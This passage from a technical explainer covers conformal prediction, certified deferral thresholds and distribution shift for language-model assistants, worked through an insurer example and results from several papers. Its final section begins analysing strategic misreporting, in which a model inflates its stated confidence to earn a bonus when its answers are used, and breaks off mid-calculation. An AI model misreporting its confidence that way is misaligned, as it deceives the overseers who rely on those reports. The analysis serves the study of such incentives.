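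Their comparison method comes from *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi about language models that judge other models' output. Such a judge gives a verdict when it is confident and escalates otherwise, with a guarantee on how often its verdicts agree with human ones. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% error target, the comparison method sent 57.1% of cases to people and Careful Judge sent 21.7%. Both figures include the labels needed to set up each system.

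The 5% target counts every escalated case as correct, so it allows a higher error rate among the cases the system decides itself. The limit on that rate is $\alpha$ divided by the share of cases the system decides. Careful Judge decided 78.3% of the cases and could have been wrong on up to 6.4% of them without exceeding the target. The comparison method decided only 42.9% and could have been wrong on up to 11.7%. Human mistakes would raise the overall error rate further, by about 0.4 percentage points at Careful Judge's escalation rate if adjusters err on 2% of claims.

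### Controlling other kinds of error

A summary of a patient's record can contain several unsupported sentences and omit several important facts, so "contains the right answer" is a poor description of what its reader needs. *Conformal risk control* replaces the miss rate with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as a setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. The analyst chooses the least cautious $\lambda$ for which

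$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration cases. The left side is what the average over $n+1$ cases would be if the new case had the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. With a loss of 1 for a set that misses the right answer, 200 cases and a target of 10%, the formula permits 19 misses, which is the number of scores above the 181st.

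Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use this method to flag unsupported sentences in medical summaries written by a language model. A second model, GPT-5-mini, scores each sentence five times on how well the record supports it, and the system flags sentences with a low average score. The loss is 1 if a summary contains an unflagged unsupported sentence, so the method controls the probability of such a summary. With a target of 15%, the average rate on new documents was between 5.7% and 12.8% across five datasets. The system flagged 8–24% of sentences and caught 83–95% of the unsupported ones. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the guarantee is relative to its judgment of which sentences are unsupported. On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the flags caught 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported.

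Omissions need two thresholds, because CARE shows the reader a sentence from the record only if it is both important and probably missing from the summary. Calibrating one threshold and adding the other afterwards would break the guarantee, since the second condition can hide omissions that the first caught. Bedi and colleagues calibrate both together with *Learn then Test*, which treats each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test. *Learn then Test* generalises the fixed-order Clopper–Pearson certificates to other losses and to several thresholds, and it doesn't require the loss to fall steadily. They put 441 combinations in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, tested whether each kept the expected loss to 15% or less, and stopped at the first failure. Of those that passed, they used the one that gave clinicians the least to read.

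The loss here is the fraction of a document's real omissions that CARE fails to show. With 95% probability over calibration samples, the expected loss is at most 15% for every combination that passed. The observed averages were 2.0–10.4%, further below the target than for unsupported sentences because this guarantee is stronger. But clinicians would have to read 26% of the source sentences in radiology reports and 72% in biomedical articles. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, CARE raised the share of omissions covered from 50.4% to 79.0% without making the reviews longer.

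### Removing claims, withholding answers

A system can delete doubtful sentences instead of flagging them. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed this in 2024 for language models' answers, using a calibrated threshold on the confidence of each claim. Bedi and colleagues note that CARE calibrates the same event for sentences, which is whether anything unsupported gets through. This guarantee is demanding because it covers the whole text. If each of ten statements in a letter to a customer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the letter has an 18% chance of containing an error.

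Deletion can therefore remove many correct statements. On CARE's conversations between doctors and patients, the system flagged an average of 3.7 sentences per summary, and by the published rates only about one of them was unsupported. A deletion rule with the same threshold would also have removed the other 2.7, while flagging leaves them in the summary for a clinician to check.

*Conformal abstention* withholds the entire answer when the model is too uncertain. The simplest version assigns a loss of 1 when the model gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. Stricter thresholds can only lower this loss, so conformal risk control applies. But it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. In the insurer's sample of 1,000 claims, the assistant makes 60 errors among the 600 claims with 95% confidence. Since $61/1{,}001$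 is about 6.1%, the insurer could use this threshold with a promised error rate of 8%, although one in ten of the assistant's own decisions is wrong.

Prediction sets also exist for free text, where nobody can list all possible answers in advance. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and keeps those above a confidence threshold. If none of the 20 is right, the set cannot contain a right answer, whatever the threshold. If this happens on 15% of questions, coverage cannot exceed 85%, so the method gives a guarantee only for miss rates above an estimated minimum.

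### What an average can hide

Many users will read "90% coverage" as a 90% chance that the set in front of them contains the right answer. The guarantee is weaker, because it averages over all cases. Suppose 80% of the insurer's water-damage claims include clear photographs, and their sets contain the right cause 95% of the time. The other 20% have no photographs, and their sets contain it only 70% of the time. Overall coverage is

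$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%.$$

An adjuster who sees mostly claims without photographs will get answer sets that omit the right cause three times in ten, even though the guarantee still holds.

The average also does not measure accuracy on the cases where the system acts. Suppose 60% of the sets contain a single cause, which is right 87% of the time, while the longer sets contain the right cause 94.5% of the time. Coverage is again 90%. The insurer's costs justify acting only when the assistant is right at least 88% of the time, and the single answers fall below that threshold even though overall coverage is above it.

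The ideal remedy would be a guarantee for each case given everything known about it. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman a year later, proved that without assumptions about the data, only sets too large to be useful can carry such a guarantee. This is because almost every claim is unique in some detail, so no earlier claim shows how often the assistant errs on exactly this combination of house, weather and policy. Without assumptions, its error rate on similar claims need not be similar.

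One compromise would be to promise 90% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least, say, 20% of claims. The insurer can do this by raising overall coverage to 98%. Even if all the misses fell into one such group, its miss rate would be at most $2\%/20\% = 10\%$. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani showed in 2021 that, when cases differ in continuous features, no assumption-free method can do much better than this crude approach. To cover groups as small as 1% of claims, the insurer would have to raise overall coverage to 99.9%, which would make most sets very long.

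### Guarantees for named groups

The task is easier if the insurer names the groups beforehand, because it can then calibrate each group separately. Statisticians call this *Mondrian* conformal prediction. Claims without photographs would get their own, higher $\hat{q}$, and their sets would grow until they contained the right cause 90% of the time. Each group needs enough labelled cases of its own. For a 1% miss rate, that means at least 99 before the method can exclude any answer.

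*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested how badly groups can fare when a single threshold decides whether a model answers or abstains. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. The hierarchical method never exceeded it in 500 trials with two models on school science questions, but the share of questions the models answered was 22–37 percentage points lower. On a harder benchmark, one model stopped answering altogether and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

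In a hierarchy, each threshold must also be calibrated on the cases that reach it. Suppose a claim goes first to the threshold for floods and, if deferred, to the threshold for all storm damage. The second threshold then receives only the flood claims that the first one deferred, which are harder than average. Calibrating it on an ordinary sample of storm claims would make it too permissive. The tested version chose all thresholds from the same labels, which slightly loosens the formal guarantee. Splitting the labels between the levels restores the full guarantee but leaves fewer labels for each level.

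Rare and serious errors are the hardest to guarantee against. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (November 2026), a study of medical images, tried to certify limits on severe mistakes in the action taken. It could certify an overall limit of 5% in two of three settings, but 1% in none. There were too few severe cases to certify 1% even if the system had made no errors on them.

### Guarantees for the cases a system acts on

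*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines *selection-conditional coverage* as coverage among the cases that a selection rule picks:

$$P(\text{set contains the correct answer} \mid \text{case selected}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the rule is fixed in advance, such as "confidence of at least 95%", the insurer can get this guarantee by calibrating only on claims that satisfy the rule, because those claims are exchangeable with the new ones that satisfy it. Exchangeability fails when the rule depends on the calibration data or on other new claims. For example, if the insurer acts on the 100 most confident claims of the day, the selected claims have been ranked against that day's other claims, but the calibration claims have not.

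Choosing a deferral threshold from the calibration data is the most common case of this problem. Wang and colleagues explain why conformal risk control doesn't solve it directly. Keeping the error rate among handled cases below $\alpha$ is the same as keeping

$$\text{errors} - \alpha \times \text{cases handled}$$

at or below zero on average. At the insurer's limit of 12%, each additional right answer lowers this quantity by 0.12 and each additional wrong one raises it by 0.88. As the threshold loosens, the total moves up and down, whereas conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in one direction only. This is why their repaired method needs a safety margin.

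The repaired promise applies to the average error rate, weighted by the number of cases handled. Suppose half of all samples lead to a threshold that handles 90% of claims with a 13% error rate, and the other half lead to one that handles 10% with a 3% error rate. The weighted average is 12%, as promised, even though half of all samples lead to an error rate of 13%.

Whatever the method, the lower bound on abstention from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* still applies. It follows from a short calculation, which also covers answers that are only partly wrong. Let $p$ be the share of cases the model answers, $\mu$ its average loss on all cases, and $M$ the largest loss a single case can have. The answered cases contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$, and the others at most $M(1-p)$, so

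$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p), \quad \text{which gives} \quad 1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{M - \alpha}.$$

When extracting names from news text with a 10% target, a 72-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.24 has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.42 on at least 35.6%. On a set of factual questions where five models had an average loss of 0.80, the minimum abstention rate was 78%.

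Actual abstention is higher for two reasons. Losses may be spread over many partly wrong outputs, so abstaining on any one of them removes little of the loss, and the confidence may rank the outputs badly. Only the second reason applies to the insurer, because the assistant's decisions on claims are either right or wrong. The paper's tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The simplest statistical bound certified 51 at strict targets, and the best one certified 80. Many of the failures were on tasks where the models were wrong too often.

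A prediction set can avoid this minimum because the model can return a larger set instead of abstaining. A person then has to choose from a longer list.

### What people do with prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered trial with 450 participants to test whether people benefit from answer sets. The tasks were to recognise objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in online comments, and classify names in sentences. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers each time, and some saw conformal sets with the same coverage. The conformal sets varied in length and were shorter on average, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

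On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers. On the emotion task they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. In a follow-up with slightly longer sets (2.8 answers instead of 2.5), their accuracy fell to 56.9%. Sets of one answer helped most, and the longer version contained fewer of them. But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, and it was also more accurate than assisted people at classifying names. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have let the model do both tasks alone. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

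Conformal sets have little benefit over a simpler display when there are more possible answers. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) recruited 600 people to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. They got 41% right without help, 63% with the model's top answer and its confidence, 64% with the top ten answers and their confidences, and 66% with a conformal set. On hard but familiar photographs, accuracy with a conformal set was 74% when the set was relatively short and 53% when it was long. When people with sets mislabeled familiar photographs, the right answer was in the set 60% of the time.

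These results are hard to compare with experiments on confidence numbers, since the set display contained no numbers. A set containing burst pipe and storm looks the same whether the model gives them 70% and 18% or 45% and 44%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory leaves open how a person should best use a set, whereas a calibrated probability can go straight into a calculation of expected cost. The length of a set can also mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with labels from several experts for the same images, and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes the experts considered unlikely.

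#### Unequal benefits

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked whether prediction sets help equally with all groups of cases. They had 600 participants identify people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. They grouped the photographs by the subject's age, and the biographies and recordings by the subject's gender. Some participants received sets built with a single threshold, and others sets built with a separate threshold for each group, which equalised coverage across groups.

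For each group, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. The last two columns give the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Largest gap in average set length, one threshold | The same, threshold per group | Ratio of benefits, one threshold | The same, threshold per group |
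|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage across groups made the benefits less equal on every task. A model that is worse on one group needs longer sets to reach the same coverage there, and longer sets help people less. For photographs of older people, the separate thresholds may have made participants perform worse than those without help, although this estimate was not statistically significant on its own. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend equalising the length of the sets instead.

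This advice makes sense for reviewers, but it lowers coverage for the group on which the model is already worse. An insurer that acts automatically on single-answer sets should still check its error rate in each group. If adjusters see the sets, the insurer should also measure how accurate their decisions are for each group, because neither the coverage nor the length of the sets guarantees equal results. All three experiments used members of the public, so the size of the effect for experienced adjusters is unknown.

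### Thresholds and sets for the three users

Suppose the insurer has 200 letters known to disclose private information and wants a monitor to detect 90% of such letters. The conformal method sets the alarm at the 20th lowest of their scores, which misses 19 of the 200 and guarantees 90% detection on average over calibration samples. To be 95% sure of 90% detection with this particular sample, the insurer needs a certified threshold, which sets the alarm at the 13th lowest score and misses only 12. Neither guarantee depends on how common violations are, which is useful for rare events, but both require new violations to resemble the 200 known ones, and neither limits the number of false alarms.

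| User | Certified threshold | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rule | Limits errors among the cases it acts on | Limits its errors as a share of all cases, unless calibrated on selected cases |
| Monitor | Can guarantee a detection rate with 95% assurance | Can guarantee detection on average, and can mark a case as undecided |
| Reviewer | Decides which cases arrive, but adds nothing about each one | Gives a shortlist whose length indicates difficulty, without the probability of each answer |

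The insurer could combine the two by using a certified threshold to decide which claims the assistant handles and giving adjusters a prediction set for the rest. It would then need to calibrate the sets separately on deferred claims. If $\hat{q}$ came from a sample of all claims, it would reflect the easy ones that adjusters never see, and the adjusters' sets could miss the right cause far more often than the promised 10%.

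## When deployment differs from the calibration data

The guarantee on a certified threshold or a prediction set holds only for cases like those in the calibration set. An insurer's claims change with the weather, the law and the customers it attracts, and the company that supplies its model may change it. Researchers call any such difference from the calibration data *distribution shift*, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on what changed.

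### Kinds of change

*Covariate shift* occurs when the mix of cases changes but the right answer to any given case does not. For example, a wet winter brings more flood claims, but each is as hard to decide as it would have been in summer. A model's confidence stays accurate if it was accurate for every type of claim, but it may not if it was accurate only on average over the old mix. An error rate certified on the old mix no longer applies.

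In *label shift*, some outcomes become more common while the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose the letters that disclose medical details increase from 10 to 20 in every 10,000. The monitor's guaranteed detection rate still holds, but the share of its alarms that are real rises from 8% to 15%, so probabilities of violation calibrated on last year's letters are now too low.

*Concept shift* changes which answer is right. If a court rules that water from a blocked drain counts as flooding, the assistant will keep deciding such claims as before, with the same confidence, and will now be wrong. No guarantee holds under concept shift, and the claims themselves look the same as they did before the ruling.

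The model or its settings can also change while the cases and their right answers stay the same. The insurer then needs new thresholds, which it can set by running the new version on the same calibration claims and comparing the results with the old labels. This requires no further work by adjusters, as long as the insurer recorded the right decision for each claim and not just whether the old version got it right.

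If a model chooses from a list of options, the list can change too, as Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIFT-JEV*. Reordering or rewording the options leaves the task the same but can change the model's confidence. If the correct option is missing, every choice is wrong and no prediction set can contain the correct answer.

### A threshold kept too long

Suppose the insurer has labelled 5,000 claims and certified a risk of 12%, its break-even point, for the threshold of 0.95. At the time, 20% of all claims were hard ones with missing documents. After a stormy autumn, 40% are. The assistant is as accurate on each type as before, and it gives 95% confidence to the same fraction of each:

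| Claims at 95% per week | Before | Wrong | After | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 300 | 3,750 | 225 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 600 |
| All | 6,000 | 600 (10%) | 5,750 | 825 (14.3%) |

Wrong decisions on these claims now cost 41,250 a week. Deferring them all would cost 34,500, so the insurer loses 6,750 a week by keeping the threshold. The assistant's output gives little sign of this loss. Its answer rate falls from 60% to 57.5%, which looks like slightly more caution, and it still reports 95% confidence on every claim it handles.

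A separate threshold for each type would have prevented the loss, because a new mix doesn't change the error rate within a type. The insurer would have acted on the easy claims at 95%, of which 6% are wrong, and deferred the hard ones, of which 30% are wrong. This would have saved 9,000 a week even before the storms. But it only works for types the insurer separated in advance.

### Changing the model's settings

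Engineers often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The temperature, which sharpens the model's probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1, may depend on a system default or a user's choice. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how changing these settings after calibration affects prediction sets. They tested eight small open-weight models on four benchmarks under all 12 combinations of three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), with a target coverage of 90%.

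In the main comparison, they fixed the deployment setting at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5 and calibrated under each of the 12 settings. The table gives averages over the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question.

| Calibration | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting as deployment | 0.902 | 7.1 |
| Different setting, average | 0.639 | 4.0 |
| Different setting, worst | 0.508 | 2.6 |
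| All settings pooled | 0.686 | 4.4 |
| MaxThr | 0.919 | 7.5 |
| Latent-Robust | 0.971 | 8.6 |

With the wrong calibration, the sets became shorter and less reliable. A user who didn't know the right answers could have mistaken the shorter sets for an improvement.

Suppose an assistant assessing a water-damage claim runs at a temperature of 1 and gives burst pipe 70%, storm 18%, flood 8% and wear 4%. Its prediction set includes every cause with a probability of at least 15%, a cutoff calibrated at that temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Burst pipe rises to 92% and storm falls to 6%, so storm drops out of the set even though the causes keep the same ranking. Calibrating at 0.5 would have produced a cutoff suited to these more concentrated probabilities.

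The drop in coverage varied widely between benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, coverage fell from 0.912 to 0.827 on average and 0.789 at worst. On DBPedia-14, where models sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the average drop was smaller, from 0.901 to 0.863, but individual models ranged from 0.795 to 0.946. The highest figure was for Qwen2.5-7B, whose coverage rose. It is so accurate on this task that the matched cutoff left some sets empty, and a looser cutoff probably let in more of its top answers. Coverage was most stable on MobileActions, which tests choosing the right function on a phone, but the worst calibration setting still left six of the eight models below target.

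Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either precision or temperature is enough to cause failures, but their averages don't separate the two causes. For any deployment setting, nine of the 11 other calibration settings have a different temperature, whatever their precision. Low temperature at deployment was clearly the riskiest condition, but it is less clear how much harm lower precision does by itself.

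#### Two conservative repairs

An insurer that knows its deployment setting should calibrate for that setting. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two repairs for systems where the setting is unknown. One of them, *MaxThr*, calibrates separately for each setting and always uses the highest of the resulting thresholds on the nonconformity score. The prediction set then includes everything the correct threshold would have included, so coverage is at least 90% in each of the 12 settings.

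*Latent-Robust* tries to infer the setting. It calibrates each threshold for a 5% miss rate instead of 10%. For a new case, it counts how many options each of the 12 thresholds would let in. A classifier uses these counts to list the plausible settings, and it leaves out the true one at most 5% of the time. The method then applies the highest of the plausible settings' thresholds. The two 5% risks add up to at most 10%, though this guarantee holds on average over settings, not for each one individually.

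MaxThr made the sets only slightly larger in this test, with 7.5 options per set instead of 7.1, but the deployment setting was a favourable one. For most of the models, a temperature of 0.5 already needed almost the highest threshold. At a higher temperature, the same threshold would include more options than necessary. Latent-Robust listed 8.6 options on average on MMLU-Pro, and for Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA it listed 4.96 out of five, which gives a reviewer almost no information. Neither method covers settings outside those tested.

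### Moving a threshold to another task

Shen took thresholds chosen on the science questions of ARC and reused them on TruthfulQA, with the error limit still at 20%. All five models in this test exceeded the limit. The last two columns show the results when Shen first fitted a separate temperature for each set of questions.

| Model | Answer rate | Error rate | Answer rate, adjusted | Error rate, adjusted |
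|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Most of these models can stay below 20% errors on ARC while answering nearly everything, so a low threshold is enough. Their stated confidence hardly falls on the harder TruthfulQA questions, so the low thresholds let nearly every answer through, and the error rate became the model's overall error rate on TruthfulQA. The adjustment helped Gemma3-12B, whose confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers moderately well on these questions, but not Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence barely does. It also requires labelled TruthfulQA questions, and anyone who has those could set a new threshold directly.

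Bedi and colleagues had more success with CARE, their system for flagging errors in medical summaries. They calibrated its omission thresholds on each of five document types in turn and applied them unchanged to the other four. The average share of omissions that the system failed to show stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

They credit the wide safety margin on the original document types, which left room for the rate to rise without exceeding the limit. For doctor-patient conversations, the rate doubled from 5.2% to 10.4% when the thresholds came from radiology reports. But the margin can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-14B had a margin of about 12 points on ARC and still exceeded the limit on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is an unusually harsh test because its questions are built around misconceptions. With the omission thresholds, clinicians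 also often saw most of the source, so there was less to miss.

The same system's check for unsupported sentences was less robust. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated it on short hospital discharge records and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence that it had not flagged, above the 15% limit. A summary counts as a failure if the check misses even one unsupported sentence, so longer texts have more chances to fail. The omission limit held in every test of this kind. It applies to a fraction of the omissions in each document, which doesn't automatically grow with length.

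### Warning signs without labels

The insurer often learns the right answers to new cases late, but it can monitor the assistant's outputs immediately. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) describes a failure that such monitoring would have caught. Six language models were fine-tuned and calibrated to classify network traffic in one dataset, then tested on traffic from another. In 12 tests of 2,000 cases each, no prediction set contained the right category.

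Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, even though two of the models ranked the right category first in more than three-quarters of cases on one dataset. The models had been almost certain on familiar traffic, so calibration had set a very strict cutoff. One model included a category only if its probability was at least 98.8%, but it never gave the right category more than 86.6% on the new traffic.

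An empty set always misses the right answer. If the guarantee still held, empty sets could be no more common than the misses it permits, so a much higher rate shows that something has changed. A system that acts only on sets with exactly one answer would have passed nearly all of these cases to people, but it would have been wrong on any it decided itself.

Other shifts make a model look more certain. The sets in the settings audit shrank without becoming empty, and *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) found the same in the tasks that failed worst. The study used gradient-boosted decision trees to fill in eight fields of supply-chain records, such as payment terms. It trained them on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later ones. Coverage of payment terms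 fell from 90.8% to 13.7%, while coverage of the sales office stayed at 99.9%.

Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight tasks. Their readings had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, so they were almost no help in telling a damaging change from a harmless one. A detector measures how much the inputs have changed, but a model may not depend on the inputs that changed. Two of the worst models relied mainly on a document number, and new records rarely reused an old number.

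Lee found a better predictor of the loss of coverage, which is the share of the model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 over the eight tasks. For a small neural network it was only 0.43 and not statistically significant, so the measure is probably of little use for language models. An insurer whose shift detector raises an alarm still needs to label some recent claims to find out whether the shift matters.

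### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, the insurer can keep using its old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of claim that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues developed this for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The weight of a case $x$ is its *likelihood ratio*,

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of cases like } x \text{ in deployment}}{\text{frequency of cases like } x \text{ in calibration}}.$$

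After the stormy autumn, hard claims have a weight of $0.4/0.2 = 2$ and easy ones $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The insurer's 5,000 labelled claims include 2,500 easy and 500 hard ones at 95% confidence, with 150 errors in each group. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 150 + 2 \times 150}{0.75 \times 2{,}500 + 2 \times 500} = \frac{412.5}{2{,}875} \approx 14.3\%,$$

which is the new error rate, without a single new label. Unequal weights do make the estimate noisier. These 3,000 claims now carry about as much information as 2,430 equally weighted ones.

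For a prediction set with miss rate $\alpha$, let $s_i$ be the nonconformity score of calibration case $i$. The method uses the smallest $\hat{q}$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le \hat{q}} w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. The new case's own weight appears in the denominator, so a type of case that was rare in calibration gets a larger set. With 200 calibration claims and a 10% miss rate, if a type of claim is more than about 22 times as common in deployment as in calibration, its set lists every possible cause.

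The insurer rarely knows the weights exactly, but it can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish recent claims from calibration claims, which needs no labels. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives a claim the probability $r$ of being recent, the weight is $r/(1-r)$. This method fails when the two groups hardly overlap. In Lee's data, such a classifier separated old records from new ones almost perfectly on all eight tasks, so nearly every old record would have had a weight close to zero, even on the task where coverage didn't fall. Reweighting also can't correct for concept shift, because the claims look the same and only their right answers have changed.

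Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the case. The insurer can estimate the new frequency of violations from the monitor's alarms. If a share $a$ of letters triggers an alarm, and the monitor still has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the frequency of violations is

$$\frac{a - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01}.$$

When violations double from 10 to 20 in 10,000, the expected number of alarms rises only from 109 to 118. Weekly counts vary by about ten alarms through chance alone, so the insurer would need many weeks of data to notice.

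### How much coverage an unknown shift can cost

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès and colleagues derive a bound that doesn't require knowing what kind of shift has occurred. The analyst gives each calibration case a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, for instance a lower weight for older cases. If the cases are independent, then

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i},$$

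where $d_i$ is the *total variation distance* between the distribution that produced case $i$ and the one that produces the new case. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

Suppose the insurer labels 100 claims a week, and claims from $k$ weeks ago are at a distance of $0.01k$ from today's. If it gives ten weeks of claims equal weight, the average distance is 0.055, and coverage is at least about 79% for a 90% target. Using only the last two weeks raises this lower bound to 87%, but leaves only 200 claims, so coverage varies more from one calibration sample to another. In practice the insurer doesn't know the distances, so the bound is a good reason to favour recent claims but doesn't give the insurer a coverage figure it can promise.

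### Adjusting after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumptions about how cases change. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The method builds the set for case $t$ with its own miss rate $\alpha_t$ and updates this rate once the right answer is known:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps.

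With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.02$, a miss changes the rate from 0.10 to

$$0.10 + 0.02\,(0.10 - 1) = 0.082.$$

With 200 calibration claims, the cutoff moves from the 181st smallest score to the 185th, and the next set may be longer. Each set that contains the right answer raises the rate by 0.002, so it takes nine of them to undo one miss. The rate therefore stays level only if one set in ten misses. Over $T$ cases, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most

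$$\frac{0.9 + \gamma}{\gamma T} = \frac{46}{T},$$

or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about half a point after 10,000, however the cases change.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so a system could meet it by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. In Lee's tests, the method raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points, but on one of those tasks the answer sets then contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers.

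The method also needs the right answer to each case before the next one arrives, which few deployments can provide. If the insurer takes four weeks to learn whether a decision was correct, the assistant will have handled some 24,000 claims before the first correction. For many claims the insurer never learns the answer, because adjusters decide only the deferred claims and nobody rechecks the others unless the insurer draws a random sample. Updating on the deferred claims alone would tune the method to the hardest cases without measuring errors on the claims the assistant decides itself.

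### Stricter thresholds after an alarm

Until labels arrive, a system can respond to signs of shift by deferring more often. Saeed and colleagues built this into SHIFT-JEV, which turns ordinary language models into decision models that choose from a list of options. It certifies a separate threshold for each known source of cases and assigns each new case to the source it most resembles. It applies a stricter threshold to any case that resembles none of the known sources, and to every case after its shift detectors raise an alarm.

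The system estimates the chance of error from signals such as the model's probabilities and the gap between its top two options. An earlier version also used the distance between a new case and the familiar ones. Saeed and colleagues removed it because unfamiliar cases can be easy, and the model can give confident wrong answers to familiar-looking questions. This agrees with Lee's findings on standard shift detectors.

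They tested the system with small open-weight models on shifted data and a target risk of 10%. Risk exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when the system used the learned estimate with a certified threshold. It exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests with certified thresholds on the model's top probability, and in 9 to 14 when the system acted on conformal sets containing a single answer. Most of the gain came from the better estimate of error and the data used for certification. Choosing thresholds by the apparent source of a case made little difference.

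One detector compares how often the model chose each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. It caught 95–99% of changes in how common the outcomes were. Detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the input missed these changes. The frequency comparison needs no labels, but it depends on a visible change in the model's choices, so it would be far less sensitive to a rise in violations from 0.1% to 0.2% of letters.

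SHIFT-JEV offers no guarantee for a shift it hasn't seen before, and Saeed and colleagues say none is possible. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Once labelled cases from the new source arrive, the system can retrain the model. It keeps the new version only if accuracy on held-out cases improves significantly and accuracy on older sources drops by no more than 5 points. This gave higher accuracy than the standard retraining methods with the smallest model, but was 0.4 to 1.4 points worse with a larger one because the rule rejected some useful updates. The system certifies a new threshold for the new source whether or not it keeps the update.

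## When the model has a reason to misreport

If the assistant earns more reward when the insurer uses its answers, it can gain by reporting a higher confidence than its own estimate. This is *strategic misreporting*, a different kind of error from those that occur because storms make claims harder to decide. Strategic misreporting requires no desire or plan, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

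### A bonus for being used

The Brier penalty makes an honest report the best one only if nothing else depends on the report. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance of being right on a claim, and it earns a bonus $b$ whenever its confidence reaches the insurer's threshold of 0.88 and the insurer uses its answer. Raising the report from 0.70 to 0.88 increases the expected penalty by

$$(0.88 - 0.70)^2 = 0.0324,$$

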